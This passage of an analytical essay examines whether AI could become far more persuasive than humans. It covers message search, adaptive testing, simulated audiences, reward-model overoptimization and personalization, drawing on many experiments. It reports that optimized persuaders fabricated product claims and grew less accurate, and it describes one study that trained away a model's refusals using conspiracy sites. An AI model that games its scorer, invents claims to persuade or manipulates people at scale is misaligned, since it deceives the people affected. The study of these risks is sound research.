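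The researchers estimated the tail exponent (a in the earlier formula) at 1.15 in this early draft and at about 1.3 in their 2019 overview. At 1.3, testing a hundred times as many candidates would multiply the best effect by more than 30. In a later version of the work, quoted in the newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*, the top 2% of ideas account for 74.8% of Bing's historical gains.

A tail this heavy changes how one should search. Suppose a company tests each idea on k users and adopts only ideas that score far above what luck could explain. It will catch nearly every idea whose true effect exceeds some multiple of the standard error, say 7σ/√k, where σ now stands for the variation between individual users. Adding up the value of everything above that threshold gives:

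value of a test on k users ∝ k^((a − 1)/2)

value of one more user ∝ k^((a − 3)/2)

If a is below 3, the exponent in the second line is negative, so the first users are worth the most, and the company should test many ideas on few people each. If a is above 3, the company learns almost nothing from the first few users and should run a few large tests. The 2018 draft estimates that Bing could have raised its expected gains by about 18% by running 20% more tests with fewer users in each. The published version, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), also recommends trying more ideas when tails are very heavy.

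A heavy tail also weakens the winner's curse for the highest-scoring messages. If the messages' true effects follow a bell curve, one should shrink every score towards the average by the same fraction. Azevedo and colleagues show that with a heavy tail, one should shrink modest leads severely and extreme ones hardly at all, because a huge score is more likely to reflect a rare success than extreme luck.

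Persuasive messages may not have a tail as heavy as Bing's, which would weaken the case for superpersuasion through search. Bing's engineers could fix things that were broken or slow, and users had no reason to resist a better results page. Bing's tail was also much thinner for effects on long-run engagement, with exponents of about 4. At that value, testing a hundred times as many messages multiplies the best effect by only 3.2. Persuasion may be closer to the long-run measures, since it has to change something that stays with people. Azevedo and colleagues warn against extending their results to other settings. They also discarded tests with any sign of trouble, because a technical fault can produce a spectacular score and make a thin tail look heavy. Spectacular results are worth retesting in any case. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, used high-powered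 tests to check whether rounded shapes on web pages attract more clicks, and found little or no effect.

But nobody has shown that the tail for persuasion is thin. Hewitt and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of ads' effects, which is little evidence about very rare messages. Even if none of their 617 ads was an extraordinary success, up to one in 200 ads of the same kind could be, so ten thousand new ads might include up to fifty. An AI could run a large search for them, whereas a campaign that tests five ads at a time would probably never find one.

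### Dropping weak messages early

The sample-size calculation assumed the same number of readers for every letter, which is wasteful. In an adaptive experiment, the experimenter uses early results to assign later readers to the letters that still look promising. For the original 10,000 letters, and a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the campaign could proceed as follows.

| Round | Letters | Readers per letter | Total readers | Letters kept |
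|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 25 | 250,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 250 | 250,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 2,500 | 250,000 | 1 |

The final winner has a true effect of roughly 5 points, and finding it took 750,000 readers and about $1.9 million. Giving all 10,000 letters 625 readers each took 6.25 million people and produced a winner worth 4.7 points. Even the best single-round test with that many people, about 2,000 letters with 3,000 readers each, produces a winner worth only about 5.1. The adaptive design gets nearly the same result with about 12% of the readers.

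It does so even though its first round is very crude. With 25 readers per letter, the standard error is 5 points, and the campaign would discard the best letter about 70% of the time. The loss is small because many of the remaining letters are almost as good.

Adaptive testing needs fewer readers, but it adds little persuasion. If the campaign tested a few hundred letters on the same 750,000 readers in a single round, the winner would have an effect of about 4.6 points, which is about half a point less than with three adaptive rounds. No testing method can find a letter better than the best one in the pile, which in this example has an effect of 5.9 points.

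Since the 1930s, statisticians have studied a similar problem called the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing among several slot machines. Azevedo and colleagues note that internet companies use bandit methods to choose recommendations and improve marketing campaigns. But adaptive tests need time between rounds. Bing usually runs a test for whole weeks because people behave differently on different days. At one round a week, a campaign that started eight weeks before a vote would get at most eight rounds.

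### A writer that learns from the results

All of these calculations assume that the AI writes every letter before learning which ones are good. An intelligent writer would read the results and write better letters next time. No breeder could have found a dachshund by searching through wolf litters, however many there were. Breeders got dachshunds by breeding from the dogs with the shortest legs, then doing the same with their puppies.

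Suppose the AI writes letters in ten rounds of 100, and models each new round on the best letter of the previous one. The new letters inherit, on average, a share h of that letter's lead over the original average, and vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the scores are accurate, then:

lead after the next round = h × current lead + 2.5

| Share of the lead inherited | Best letter after 1,000 letters, in points |
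|---|---|
| None | 5.2 |
| Half | 7.0 |
| All | 27 |

If new letters inherit nothing, the AI is searching blindly. If they inherit half, the lead levels off at 5 points, so the letters never get much beyond 7, however many rounds follow. If they inherit everything, each round adds 2.5 points, and after about 40 rounds the letters would pass 100 points, which is impossible. Either the inherited share or the variation must therefore shrink as the letters approach the listener's limit. But before then, an AI could go far beyond the best of a million blind attempts. I think this is the best reply to the diminishing-returns argument, and it shifts the dispute from the number of messages to how much a writer can learn from each one.

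The campaign archive suggests that human campaigners, at least, learn little of lasting use from testing ads. Assistants rated every ad on features that scholars and consultants consider important, such as tone, messenger and emotional appeal. Across 39 comparisons between elections, Hewitt and colleagues found only one feature with a consistent and statistically significant association. "Pushier" ads did more for a candidate's favourability in both sets of 2020 races, but this did not hold for vote choice. What worked in 2018 often failed in 2020. A campaign that modelled its new ads on the most effective ones from the last election would therefore have gained only a small part of their advantage.

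Lessons may last longer within a single election, where an AI could run many rounds of tests. It might also notice patterns for which the assistants had no category. The researchers accept that features they did not test could predict success better, and that campaigns may learn from experiments in ways their analysis misses. Human teams have been using such tests more often. Swayable tested ads in 20% of the closest House races in 2018 and in 56% of them in 2022. Average effects in the archive were lower in 2020 than in 2018, so there is no sign yet that campaigns' ads are becoming more persuasive, but the races differed too much for this to be strong evidence.

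A more capable model may also write better letters from the start, before it has seen any results. Hackenburg, Röttger and colleagues tested whether larger models do this, in an experiment first described in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) and published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. They asked 24 language models to write messages of about 200 words on American policy issues such as immigration and healthcare. The smallest model had 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and the largest were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then among the best available. The researchers then compared the opinions of nearly 26,000 Americans, who had read an AI's message, a human's message or none.

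A model of average size shifted opinions by 5.77 points, about as much as a human writer did. Persuasiveness grew roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size added a similar small amount. According to a summary by Bocconi University, where Röttger works, a further tenfold increase, from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters, is expected to add less than 1 point. The advantage of larger models disappeared once the researchers adjusted for whether a message was coherent, grammatical and on topic. Larger models mostly wrote fewer bad messages, and their good messages were no better than those of smaller models.

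The preprint concluded that there might be "an imminent ceiling" on what larger models could gain with single messages. This was a reasonable reading at the time, although the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) noted that better training data or specialised training might matter more than size. The researchers had not trained their models to persuade or let them respond to the reader. Since then, more capable models have replaced GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and AI beat human persuaders by several points in the 2026 conversation experiments.

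The two sets of experiments used different countries and issues, so a difference in the size of the AI's effects isn't necessarily progress. Comparing AI with humans is more informative. AI and human writers were about equally persuasive with single messages, but AI was far more persuasive in conversation. The humans could respond to the listener too, so the format alone doesn't explain AI's lead. Either the newer models are better persuaders in general, or AI can make more use of a conversation than people can. Under either explanation, the average effect rose by several points without anyone searching through a million messages. This rise is larger than the gain the bell-curve formula gives for going from a hundred letters to a million.

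## Simulated audiences in place of real listeners

Testing ten thousand letters about the high street on real residents would take millions of readers. An AI could practise instead on a simulated audience, a model that stands in for real listeners and predicts their reactions. The proposal has four steps:

1. Build a model of the listeners. The simplest method is to tell a language model to answer as, say, a 58-year-old shop owner who drives to work. A more laborious one is to train a model on records of how real people reacted to real messages.
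2. Write many messages and let the simulated audience score them.
3. Keep the messages with the best scores, or use the scores to train the writer, so that it produces more messages of that kind.
4. Use the winning messages, or the trained writer, on real people.

This would save time as well as money, since a simulated town can read a new letter every few seconds.

Simulated listeners would also give AI practice it mostly lacks. Language models learn about people mainly by reading what people have written, which teaches them what a shop owner is likely to say about cars but much less about how a particular argument would change her opinion. Hiring enough people to practise on would be very expensive. A company with a popular chatbot has records of many arguments, some of which end with the user conceding the point, but users choose what to argue about, and some concede only to be polite.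 The value of practising on simulated listeners therefore depends largely on whether they react as real ones do.

### What simulated listeners can predict

The best-known evidence is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), in which Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to forecast the results of 70 survey experiments with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. According to the summary in El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), the forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, where 1 would be perfect, and rivalled those of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments held out from the main set, so the accuracy did not come simply from memorised published results.

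A high correlation across 70 different experiments doesn't mean that a model can rank fifty similar letters. It is easier to tell a strong treatment from a useless one than to tell a good letter from a slightly better one. Suppose that the forecast errors are independent of the true effects. A correlation of 0.85 then implies that the typical error is about 0.62 times the standard deviation of the effects. If the letters' effects vary only a fifth as much as those of the experiments, and the errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to:

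r = 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.62²) ≈ 0.31

Even a correlation of 0.31 would be useful. For the high street letters, whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, that correlation is as informative as showing each letter to about 65 real readers. The campaign could use the simulated audience to cut 10,000 letters to 100, then test each of those on 625 residents. The winner would have a true effect of about 4.5 points, compared with 3.8 if the campaign had picked the 100 letters at random.

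The figure of 0.31 depends on invented letters, and the real one could be lower. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had language models rate how persuasive various arguments were. The ratings did not correlate well with human judgements, though newer models may do better.

Predicting one particular person is a different task. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The simulated people matched the real people's answers 85% as well as the real people matched their own answers two weeks later. At that ratio, if someone repeated 80% of her answers, her simulated version would get 68% of them right.

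Later tests were less encouraging. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) used extensive earlier survey data to build models of individual people, called "digital twins", and compared the twins' answers with those people's answers in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's own was only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's, which makes twins less useful for finding unusual messages with unusually large effects.

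These tests mostly concern people's answers, but a persuader needs to know what would change those answers. A twin may correctly report that a resident opposes the closure, yet react differently than she would to the same letter. Nobody can check this directly for a single resident, because she cannot both read the letter and not read it. Researchers can only check whether the twins' predicted changes match real ones across a group.

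### When the score rises and the effect falls

Errors in a simulated audience are more dangerous than errors from small samples. If 65 residents happen to overrate a letter, another 65 will probably correct the mistake. But a simulated audience that overrates a certain kind of letter will do so every time, and an AI writer trained on its scores will learn to produce that kind. This can lead to overoptimization, where pushing the predicted score higher stops improving the real result or makes it worse.

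*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this happens with reward models, which learn from human choices to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a language model's replies to score highly on one of the smaller models, and then scored those replies with the large model. The replies answered ordinary instructions and were not attempts at persuasion.

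At first both scores rose. Then the smaller model's score kept rising while the large model's score peaked and fell. The curves depend on how far the writer has moved from its original habits. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and defined the distance d as its square root. For picking the best of n texts:

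d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

true gain = d × (α − βd)

For reinforcement learning:

true gain = d × (α − β ln d)

Here α describes how much the first steps help, and β how quickly errors in the score reduce the gain. With best-of-n selection, the true gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 texts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

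The table applies the formula to letters about the high street, with invented values of 2 for α and 0.6 for β. For simplicity, the predicted gain is assumed to rise by 2 points for each unit of distance.

| Letters scored | Distance d | Predicted gain, in points | True gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
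| 1,000,000 | 3.6 | 7.2 | −0.5 |

The campaign would do best to stop after about 43 letters. With a million, it would send out the letter that the simulated audience scored highest, which would be worse than an average one.

The winner's curse cannot explain such a fall. If a score is the true effect plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then a higher score always means a higher expected effect. For the true effect to fall, some texts must score highly because of features that don't persuade real people. For example, simulated residents might like letters that mention the community, and the search might find one that mentions it in every sentence, which real residents could find off-putting.

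Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data made overoptimization less severe, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A writer with five times as many parameters did not overoptimize more. Its true score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, and it gained less from optimization because it had started out better. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that a more capable AI would exploit a flawed audience more effectively, but the researchers compared only two sizes of writer, both small by today's standards.

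Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) support the general pattern in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of humans and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to predict its choices. They propose a new law for how performance depends on optimisation when the scores are based on limited preference data, and report that it explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments. In their account too, the true result can level off or get worse beyond a certain amount of optimisation.

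### Messages unlike any in the data

Superpersuasion by search may require messages very unlike anything people have written, but a simulated audience learns from reactions to existing messages. Suppose the campaign's records show that letters with one compliment to the reader did better than letters with none, and letters with two did better still. A model that simply continues the trend will give a very high score to a letter with thirty compliments, even though a real resident would think the writer was mocking her.

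The model can also underrate a strange letter that would have worked very well. The search discards that letter, so nobody learns that it would have worked, but it selects the letters that the model overrates. The further a search moves from familiar messages, the more its winners will tend to be overrated, unless the model has learned something general about how people change their minds.

Some models do work far outside their data. Engineers can predict whether a new kind of bridge will stand because they know the laws that govern steel and concrete. A future AI that understood human reasoning equally well could in principle predict reactions to messages that nobody has tried. But we know of no comparable laws for how a shop owner reacts to a letter, and a correlation of 0.2 for digital twins suggests that current models are far from finding them.

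A more practical reply is to keep checking the simulation against real people. The campaign could test the highest-scoring letters on a few thousand residents, add the results to the training data, and search again. Each round would widen the range of messages the simulated audience has been trained on, which could make an AI much more persuasive. Simulation would make each real test more productive, but every round would still need real listeners, which would bring back some of the cost and delay.

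### Persuaders trained on simulated listeners

Several groups have carried out the first three steps of the proposal, but few have reached the fourth. El and Zou trained two small language models, each with 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters. For each product, candidate or story, the model being trained wrote two messages, and the characters commented on them and chose one. One training method taught the model to imitate the messages that most characters preferred, and the other also taught it to predict the characters' comments.

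After training, the writer models usually beat their original versions with the simulated audience, but only slightly. They won between 50.1% and 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement. The researchers then tested Llama's sales pitches on real people. Participants saw an old and a new description of the same product and said which would make them more likely to buy it. They chose the new one in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had chosen it 55.9% of the time.

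This is a striking match, but chance could have moved the human figure by about 3 points in either direction, and by more if the same people made many of the choices. It is also a single case, and its simulated gain was among the largest for sales. The other trained sales model hardly improved even in simulation, and the researchers did not test the political statements on people. Nobody had to buy anything, and because there was no control group, the result shows which description people preferred but not how much either one increased their wish to buy.

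The training also made many messages less honest. The researchers call competitive success that brings such harms "Moloch's Bargain". In one example, the original pitch for a watch case didn't mention its material, but a trained writer claimed it was silicone, which the product description did not support. The relative increases are large but often start from a low base. Another language model judged that 1.7% of one writer's social media posts contained disinformation before training and 4.8% after, an increase of 189%. For the other writer, the share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. When the researchers described the simulated voters only by facts such as age and income, disinformation in campaign statements did not increase on average, although populist language did.

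A simulated customer never receives the product, so the writer loses nothing by inventing a silicone case. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge. If so, part of what the writers learned is overoptimization and would stop working once customers discovered the fabrications. The human test could not show this because participants could judge only from the descriptions.

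Other researchers have trained persuaders for whole conversations, and their reported gains come from simulated listeners. Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to train a model with only 3 billion parameters, which became about as good as much larger models at shifting a simulated listener's opinion. They recruited 45 people to read transcripts and judge whether the simulated listener's decisions were reasonable, not to be persuaded themselves.

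Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a persuader using a measurement that no real listener offers. After every turn, they asked a hidden copy of the simulated listener yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was more open to the proposal than before, and recorded the probability that it would answer yes. These probabilities gave the persuader a score for each reply instead of one score at the end. In 120 test scenarios, it obtained full agreement in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best persuader trained without these scores and 25.8% for the best untrained model.

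The researchers made the simulated listeners more stubborn than usual by giving them hidden reasons for resisting and rules for how resistance develops. Under one rule, a listener becomes permanently immune to a strategy after the persuader has used it more than twice without progress. Psychologists have found that repetition can backfire, but the researchers chose the exact threshold. A persuader trained on such listeners may partly learn the researchers' assumptions about people.

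Simulated listeners can also be far too easy to persuade. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) trained and evaluated an AI fundraiser for Save the Children on simulated donors. In their sample conversation, the donor calls giving "a fantastic opportunity" after hearing very little about the charity. When asked how much it would like to give, it replies as if it were the fundraiser, asking whether two dollars would feel comfortable. Real donors are harder to persuade, and some agree to give and then don't. The researchers included a penalty for such changes of mind, which reduced them in the simulation.

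One remedy is to train persuaders on a wider range of simulated listeners. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated judges who decide old criminal cases. Some update their beliefs correctly, while others make mistakes that psychologists have observed in people, such as changing their beliefs less than the evidence warrants. Persuaders trained on this mixture changed simulated beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than persuaders trained only on perfectly rational judges. The study's human participants checked how the researchers' software had labelled the evidence, but none served as listeners.

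In three of these projects, the training also helped the persuader against language models it had not practised on, so it had learned more than the quirks of one model. But success with a second model is weak evidence of success with people, because language models learn from much of the same text and may share many quirks. The Diplomacy program that had played only against itself also did well against opponents of its own kind.

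### The 2025 levers study

The largest test of a simulated audience with real listeners is part of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025), a study of what makes AI persuasive. The study included 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. It measured persuasion in the same way as the later experiments with debaters, and the persuasive conversations averaged nine minutes and seven turns.

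The researchers collected 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o, along with the listeners' ratings. They used these to train a second copy of GPT-4o as a reward model, which predicted how much the listener's opinion would move, given the conversation up to that point. In new conversations, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and 20 in the last of the three studies. The reward model scored them, and the listener saw only the highest-scoring one. This simulated audience had learned from real changes of opinion, unlike the characters in El and Zou's experiment.

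The table shows how much this and the other levers added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies, open-source models | 2.3 |
| Reward model chooses replies, models trained by leading developers | 0.6 |
| Training on about 9,000 successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.3 |
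| Tenfold increase in the computation used to train the model | 1.6 |
| Personalization | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |

The reward model raised the effect of Llama with 8 billion parameters, the smallest model in this comparison, from about 6 to about 9 points. This made a model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is good evidence that the proposal can work with real people. But the 2.3-point gain came from about seven choices per conversation, so each choice among 12 replies added only about a third of a point.

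Either the replies differed little in their true effects, or the reward model could not identify the better ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect the first explanation for leading developers' models, whose replies were probably more alike. In that case, a search among more varied replies could achieve more. The reward model chose only among replies written under the same instructions, and the researchers expect that choosing among replies written under different instructions would have worked better. If the second explanation is right, more varied replies would help less, and the reward model would have to improve.

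Imitating successful conversations did little, perhaps because many of them succeeded thanks to easily persuaded listeners. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, seem to have found the opposite. They trained a small model on persuasive arguments and tested its texts on 835 Americans. Opinions moved 0.18 points on the researchers' rating scale, compared with 0.10 before this training. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments brought no significant gain. However, the researchers had first trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests, so the initial improvement may just show that ordinary arguments persuade better than texts in the style of those sites. They also did not preregister their analysis.

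The largest single difference in the levers study was between two versions of GPT-4o. It came from a change OpenAI had made to the model's training, which the researchers did not control and outsiders don't know the details of. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably trained with far more computation. Larger models were reliably more persuasive when they had the same conversational training, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from zero among models their developers had trained in different ways. The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points, slightly less than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

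The researchers also randomly assigned the models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling the models to offer facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology did worse than that basic instruction, including appeals to the listener's own moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views. No form of personalization, from telling the model the listener's initial opinion to training it with demographic and political data, added as much as 1 point.

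More persuasive models were often less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of the factual claims in the conversations as mostly accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. In the open-source models, the reward model lowered accuracy by about 2 points, while imitating successful conversations raised it by about 5.

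The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A scorer that predicts only changes of opinion does not check whether claims are true, so a model that produces many claims quickly can become less accurate even if the errors do not make it more persuasive.

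Finally, the researchers estimated the combined effect of all the levers. They used one part of the data to predict which conversations in the rest would be most persuasive, then measured the effect of the top 500, which avoids most of the winner's curse. The average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for a typical condition. Among people who had initially disagreed, it was 26.5 points. Nearly 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate. The average listener's limit for a short political chat is therefore probably at least about 16 points. The experiment cannot show how much higher it is, because the reward model could select only from replies that existing models had written.

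## Messages fitted to a detailed model of one person

The letter that does best across a whole town may be the wrong letter for a particular resident. One shopkeeper on the high street worries about deliveries, while the man next door, who sells the same things, still resents the council for refusing him a licence ten years ago. Personalization means choosing or writing a message for one listener from information about that person. The argument that it could take AI past the human ceiling has three steps:

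1. People differ in which messages move them.
2. A persuader who knows a person closely can predict which message will move her most.
3. By giving each listener that message, the persuader can achieve a larger average effect than any single message sent to everyone.

A canvasser can know a few residents this well, but an AI could keep a detailed model of every resident. Even a tiny gain from fitting messages to each person would make the third step true, so the dispute is mostly about its size.

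### What the gain depends on

A letter may work on a resident because she is easy to persuade, because it is a good letter for anyone, or because it suits her in particular. Only the last is a reason to send different people different letters. Write τ for the standard deviation of these personal differences, after subtracting each letter's average effect and each person's general persuadability. Write ρ for the correlation between the persuader's predictions of the differences and their true values, and z, as before, for the expected lead of the best of n letters. If all the letters are equally good on average, then:

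gain from personalization = ρ × z × τ

With a spread of 1 point, 100 letters (z ≈ 2.5) and a correlation of 0.3, personalization adds about 0.75 points.

Usually some letters are better than others for everyone, which makes the best single letter harder to beat. If the letters' average effects have a standard deviation of σ, and the campaign knows them exactly, then:

gain over the best single letter = z × (√(σ² + ρ²τ²) − σ)

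The table uses 100 letters and a τ of 1 point.

| Correlation ρ | Gain if all letters are equally good on average | Gain if average effects also vary by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 (perfect prediction) | 2.5 | 1.0 |

A campaign can get closer to the middle column by first finding the best letter and then writing a hundred versions of it. But those versions are similar, so people's reactions to them probably differ less.

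Poor predictions can also do harm. If the persuader's guesses are the true differences plus random error, a correlation of 0.3 means that the guesses vary more than three times as much as the differences. A careful persuader would shrink the guesses to correct for this. One that used them unadjusted would keep rejecting good letters for letters that only seemed to suit the resident. If the letters' average effects vary by 1 point, it would do about 1.1 points worse than the best single letter.

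As with the digital twins, researchers can check such differences only across groups, so they cannot measure τ directly. They can measure only the product ρτ, the part of the differences that the available facts can predict. Harukawa (2021), a working paper on microtargeting (using personal data to fit political messages to small groups or individuals), cites a large study of presidential campaign ads, which had small effects that hardly differed between kinds of people. This seems to leave little room for targeting, but even if old and young voters react alike, people may still differ in ways unrelated to age.

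### Ads and short messages

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested targeting that selects from finished ads. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first showed video ads about an immigration bill or universal basic income to different groups among more than 23,000 people, and used the results to train a model to predict which ad would work best on whom. They then compared three strategies on over 5,000 new people: showing the ad that had done best overall, a random ad, or an ad the model picked using one to four personal characteristics.

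Targeting by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad. If the best ad moved support by 3 points, targeting would add about 2 more. But the benefit differed considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign.

Using more characteristics brought no further gain. Other traits may not matter much, or the model may have had too little data to use them. Suppose 20,000 people each see one of 20 ads. Splitting each ad's 1,000 viewers by party leaves 500 per group, and if answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of a group's average is about 1.1 points. Splitting them by four yes-or-no characteristics leaves about 62 per group and a standard error of over 3 points. A good model can pool information across similar groups, but finding small personal differences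 still takes far more people than finding a good ad.

A language model can tailor a message to one person without first testing ads on people like her. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts gave 8,587 Americans either no message or a message of about 200 words by GPT-4 on one of four policy issues. GPT-4 wrote some of the messages using between one and nine details about the reader, such as age, occupation and party, and others using false details or none.

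| Message | Average effect in points |
|---|---|
| Written without personal facts | 6.20 |
| Written for the reader's true attributes | 4.83 |
| Written for false attributes | 3.12 |

The first two effects are not statistically distinguishable. On two of the issues, support for NATO and sanctions on China, the tailored messages did significantly worse than the general ones. Each additional fact changed the effect by only 0.13 points, which could be due to chance.

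Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best case for a policy may depend little on who is reading. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have misjudged what people in a group think, or treated everyone in the group as its typical member. A message written for an imagined average Democrat can put off Democrats who differ from that average. The last two explanations concern the model's predictions, which a better model could improve.

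*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI messages shifted attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and that neither personal tailoring nor a conversation clearly beat one general message.

Other experiments have given more support to tailoring. Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT match advertisements, political appeals and health messages to people's personality or ideology. According to the summary in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), readers found the matched messages more persuasive, and the messages did better on outcomes such as willingness to pay or donate. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) also reports an advantage for ads that match the reader's personality. It estimates that moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000.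 It counts readers as persuaded if they rated the ad's persuasiveness at or above the midpoint of a five-point scale, so the figure isn't a count of changed votes. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three later studies in which pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of such ads.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured actual but very small donations. They sorted Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant read six posts for cancer charities, written by GPT-4.5 or by people, and could split a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. The posts were general, tailored to the reader's group, or tailored to a very different group. In the first experiment, with 658 people, the only clear effect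 of tailoring was that posts written for the wrong group drew smaller donations. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts drew larger donations. Because all six charities competed for the same 10 cents, a tailored post could take money from another charity without making anyone more generous.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compare personalized messages with different alternatives. In Hackenburg and Margetts' data, messages tailored to a person's actual attributes did 1.7 points better than messages tailored to the wrong attributes, but 1.4 points worse than general messages. Although neither difference is statistically significant, they illustrate how the same messages can make personalization look helpful or harmful depending on the comparison. Experiments that compare matched with mismatched ads test whether a mismatch hurts, but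 a campaign needs to know whether a match beats its best general message.

People's opinions of a message can also differ from its effect on them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality during conversations about charity changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations. Readers could likewise find a tailored ad convincing without changing their opinions any more than they would after seeing a generic one.

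Many experiments are also too small to detect the gain in the worked example. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment needs about 35,000 people across two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.75-point difference between them. Adjusting for initial opinions reduces this to about 8,700 if it halves the standard deviation. An experiment with a few hundred people may therefore find no significant difference even if there is a gain of that size. When a small experiment finds a significant gain, the estimate will usually be too large.

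### Debates with GPT-4

*AI is Not Normal Technology* cited an experiment from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) against Narayanan and Kapoor. In the experiment, 900 people took part in 600 ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

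The odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal information about them than when it was a human without that information. The odds were 22% higher with GPT-4 without the information and 16% lower with a human who had it, but chance could explain either of those two differences.

The published article concluded that personal information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. In September, an *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that conclusion because a calculation error had affected the direct comparison. Informed GPT-4 had 49% higher odds than uninformed GPT-4, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher. This means the informed version would be more persuasive in about 60% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, with a plausible range of 49% to 69%. The result that informed GPT-4 beat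 uninformed humans still stands, but it cannot show how much of GPT-4's advantage came from the information and how much from its skill at debating.

The informed humans' failure to do better may have been chance. Another possible explanation is that people are bad at setting aside their own reactions, as Stafford suggests in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*. Young, progressive campaign workers, for example, may assume that whatever works on them will also work on swing voters who care much less about politics. People given a list of facts about a stranger may make the same mistake. An AI might avoid it, which would give AI an advantage over humans at personalization even if personalization helped neither very much.

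### Richer data and memory

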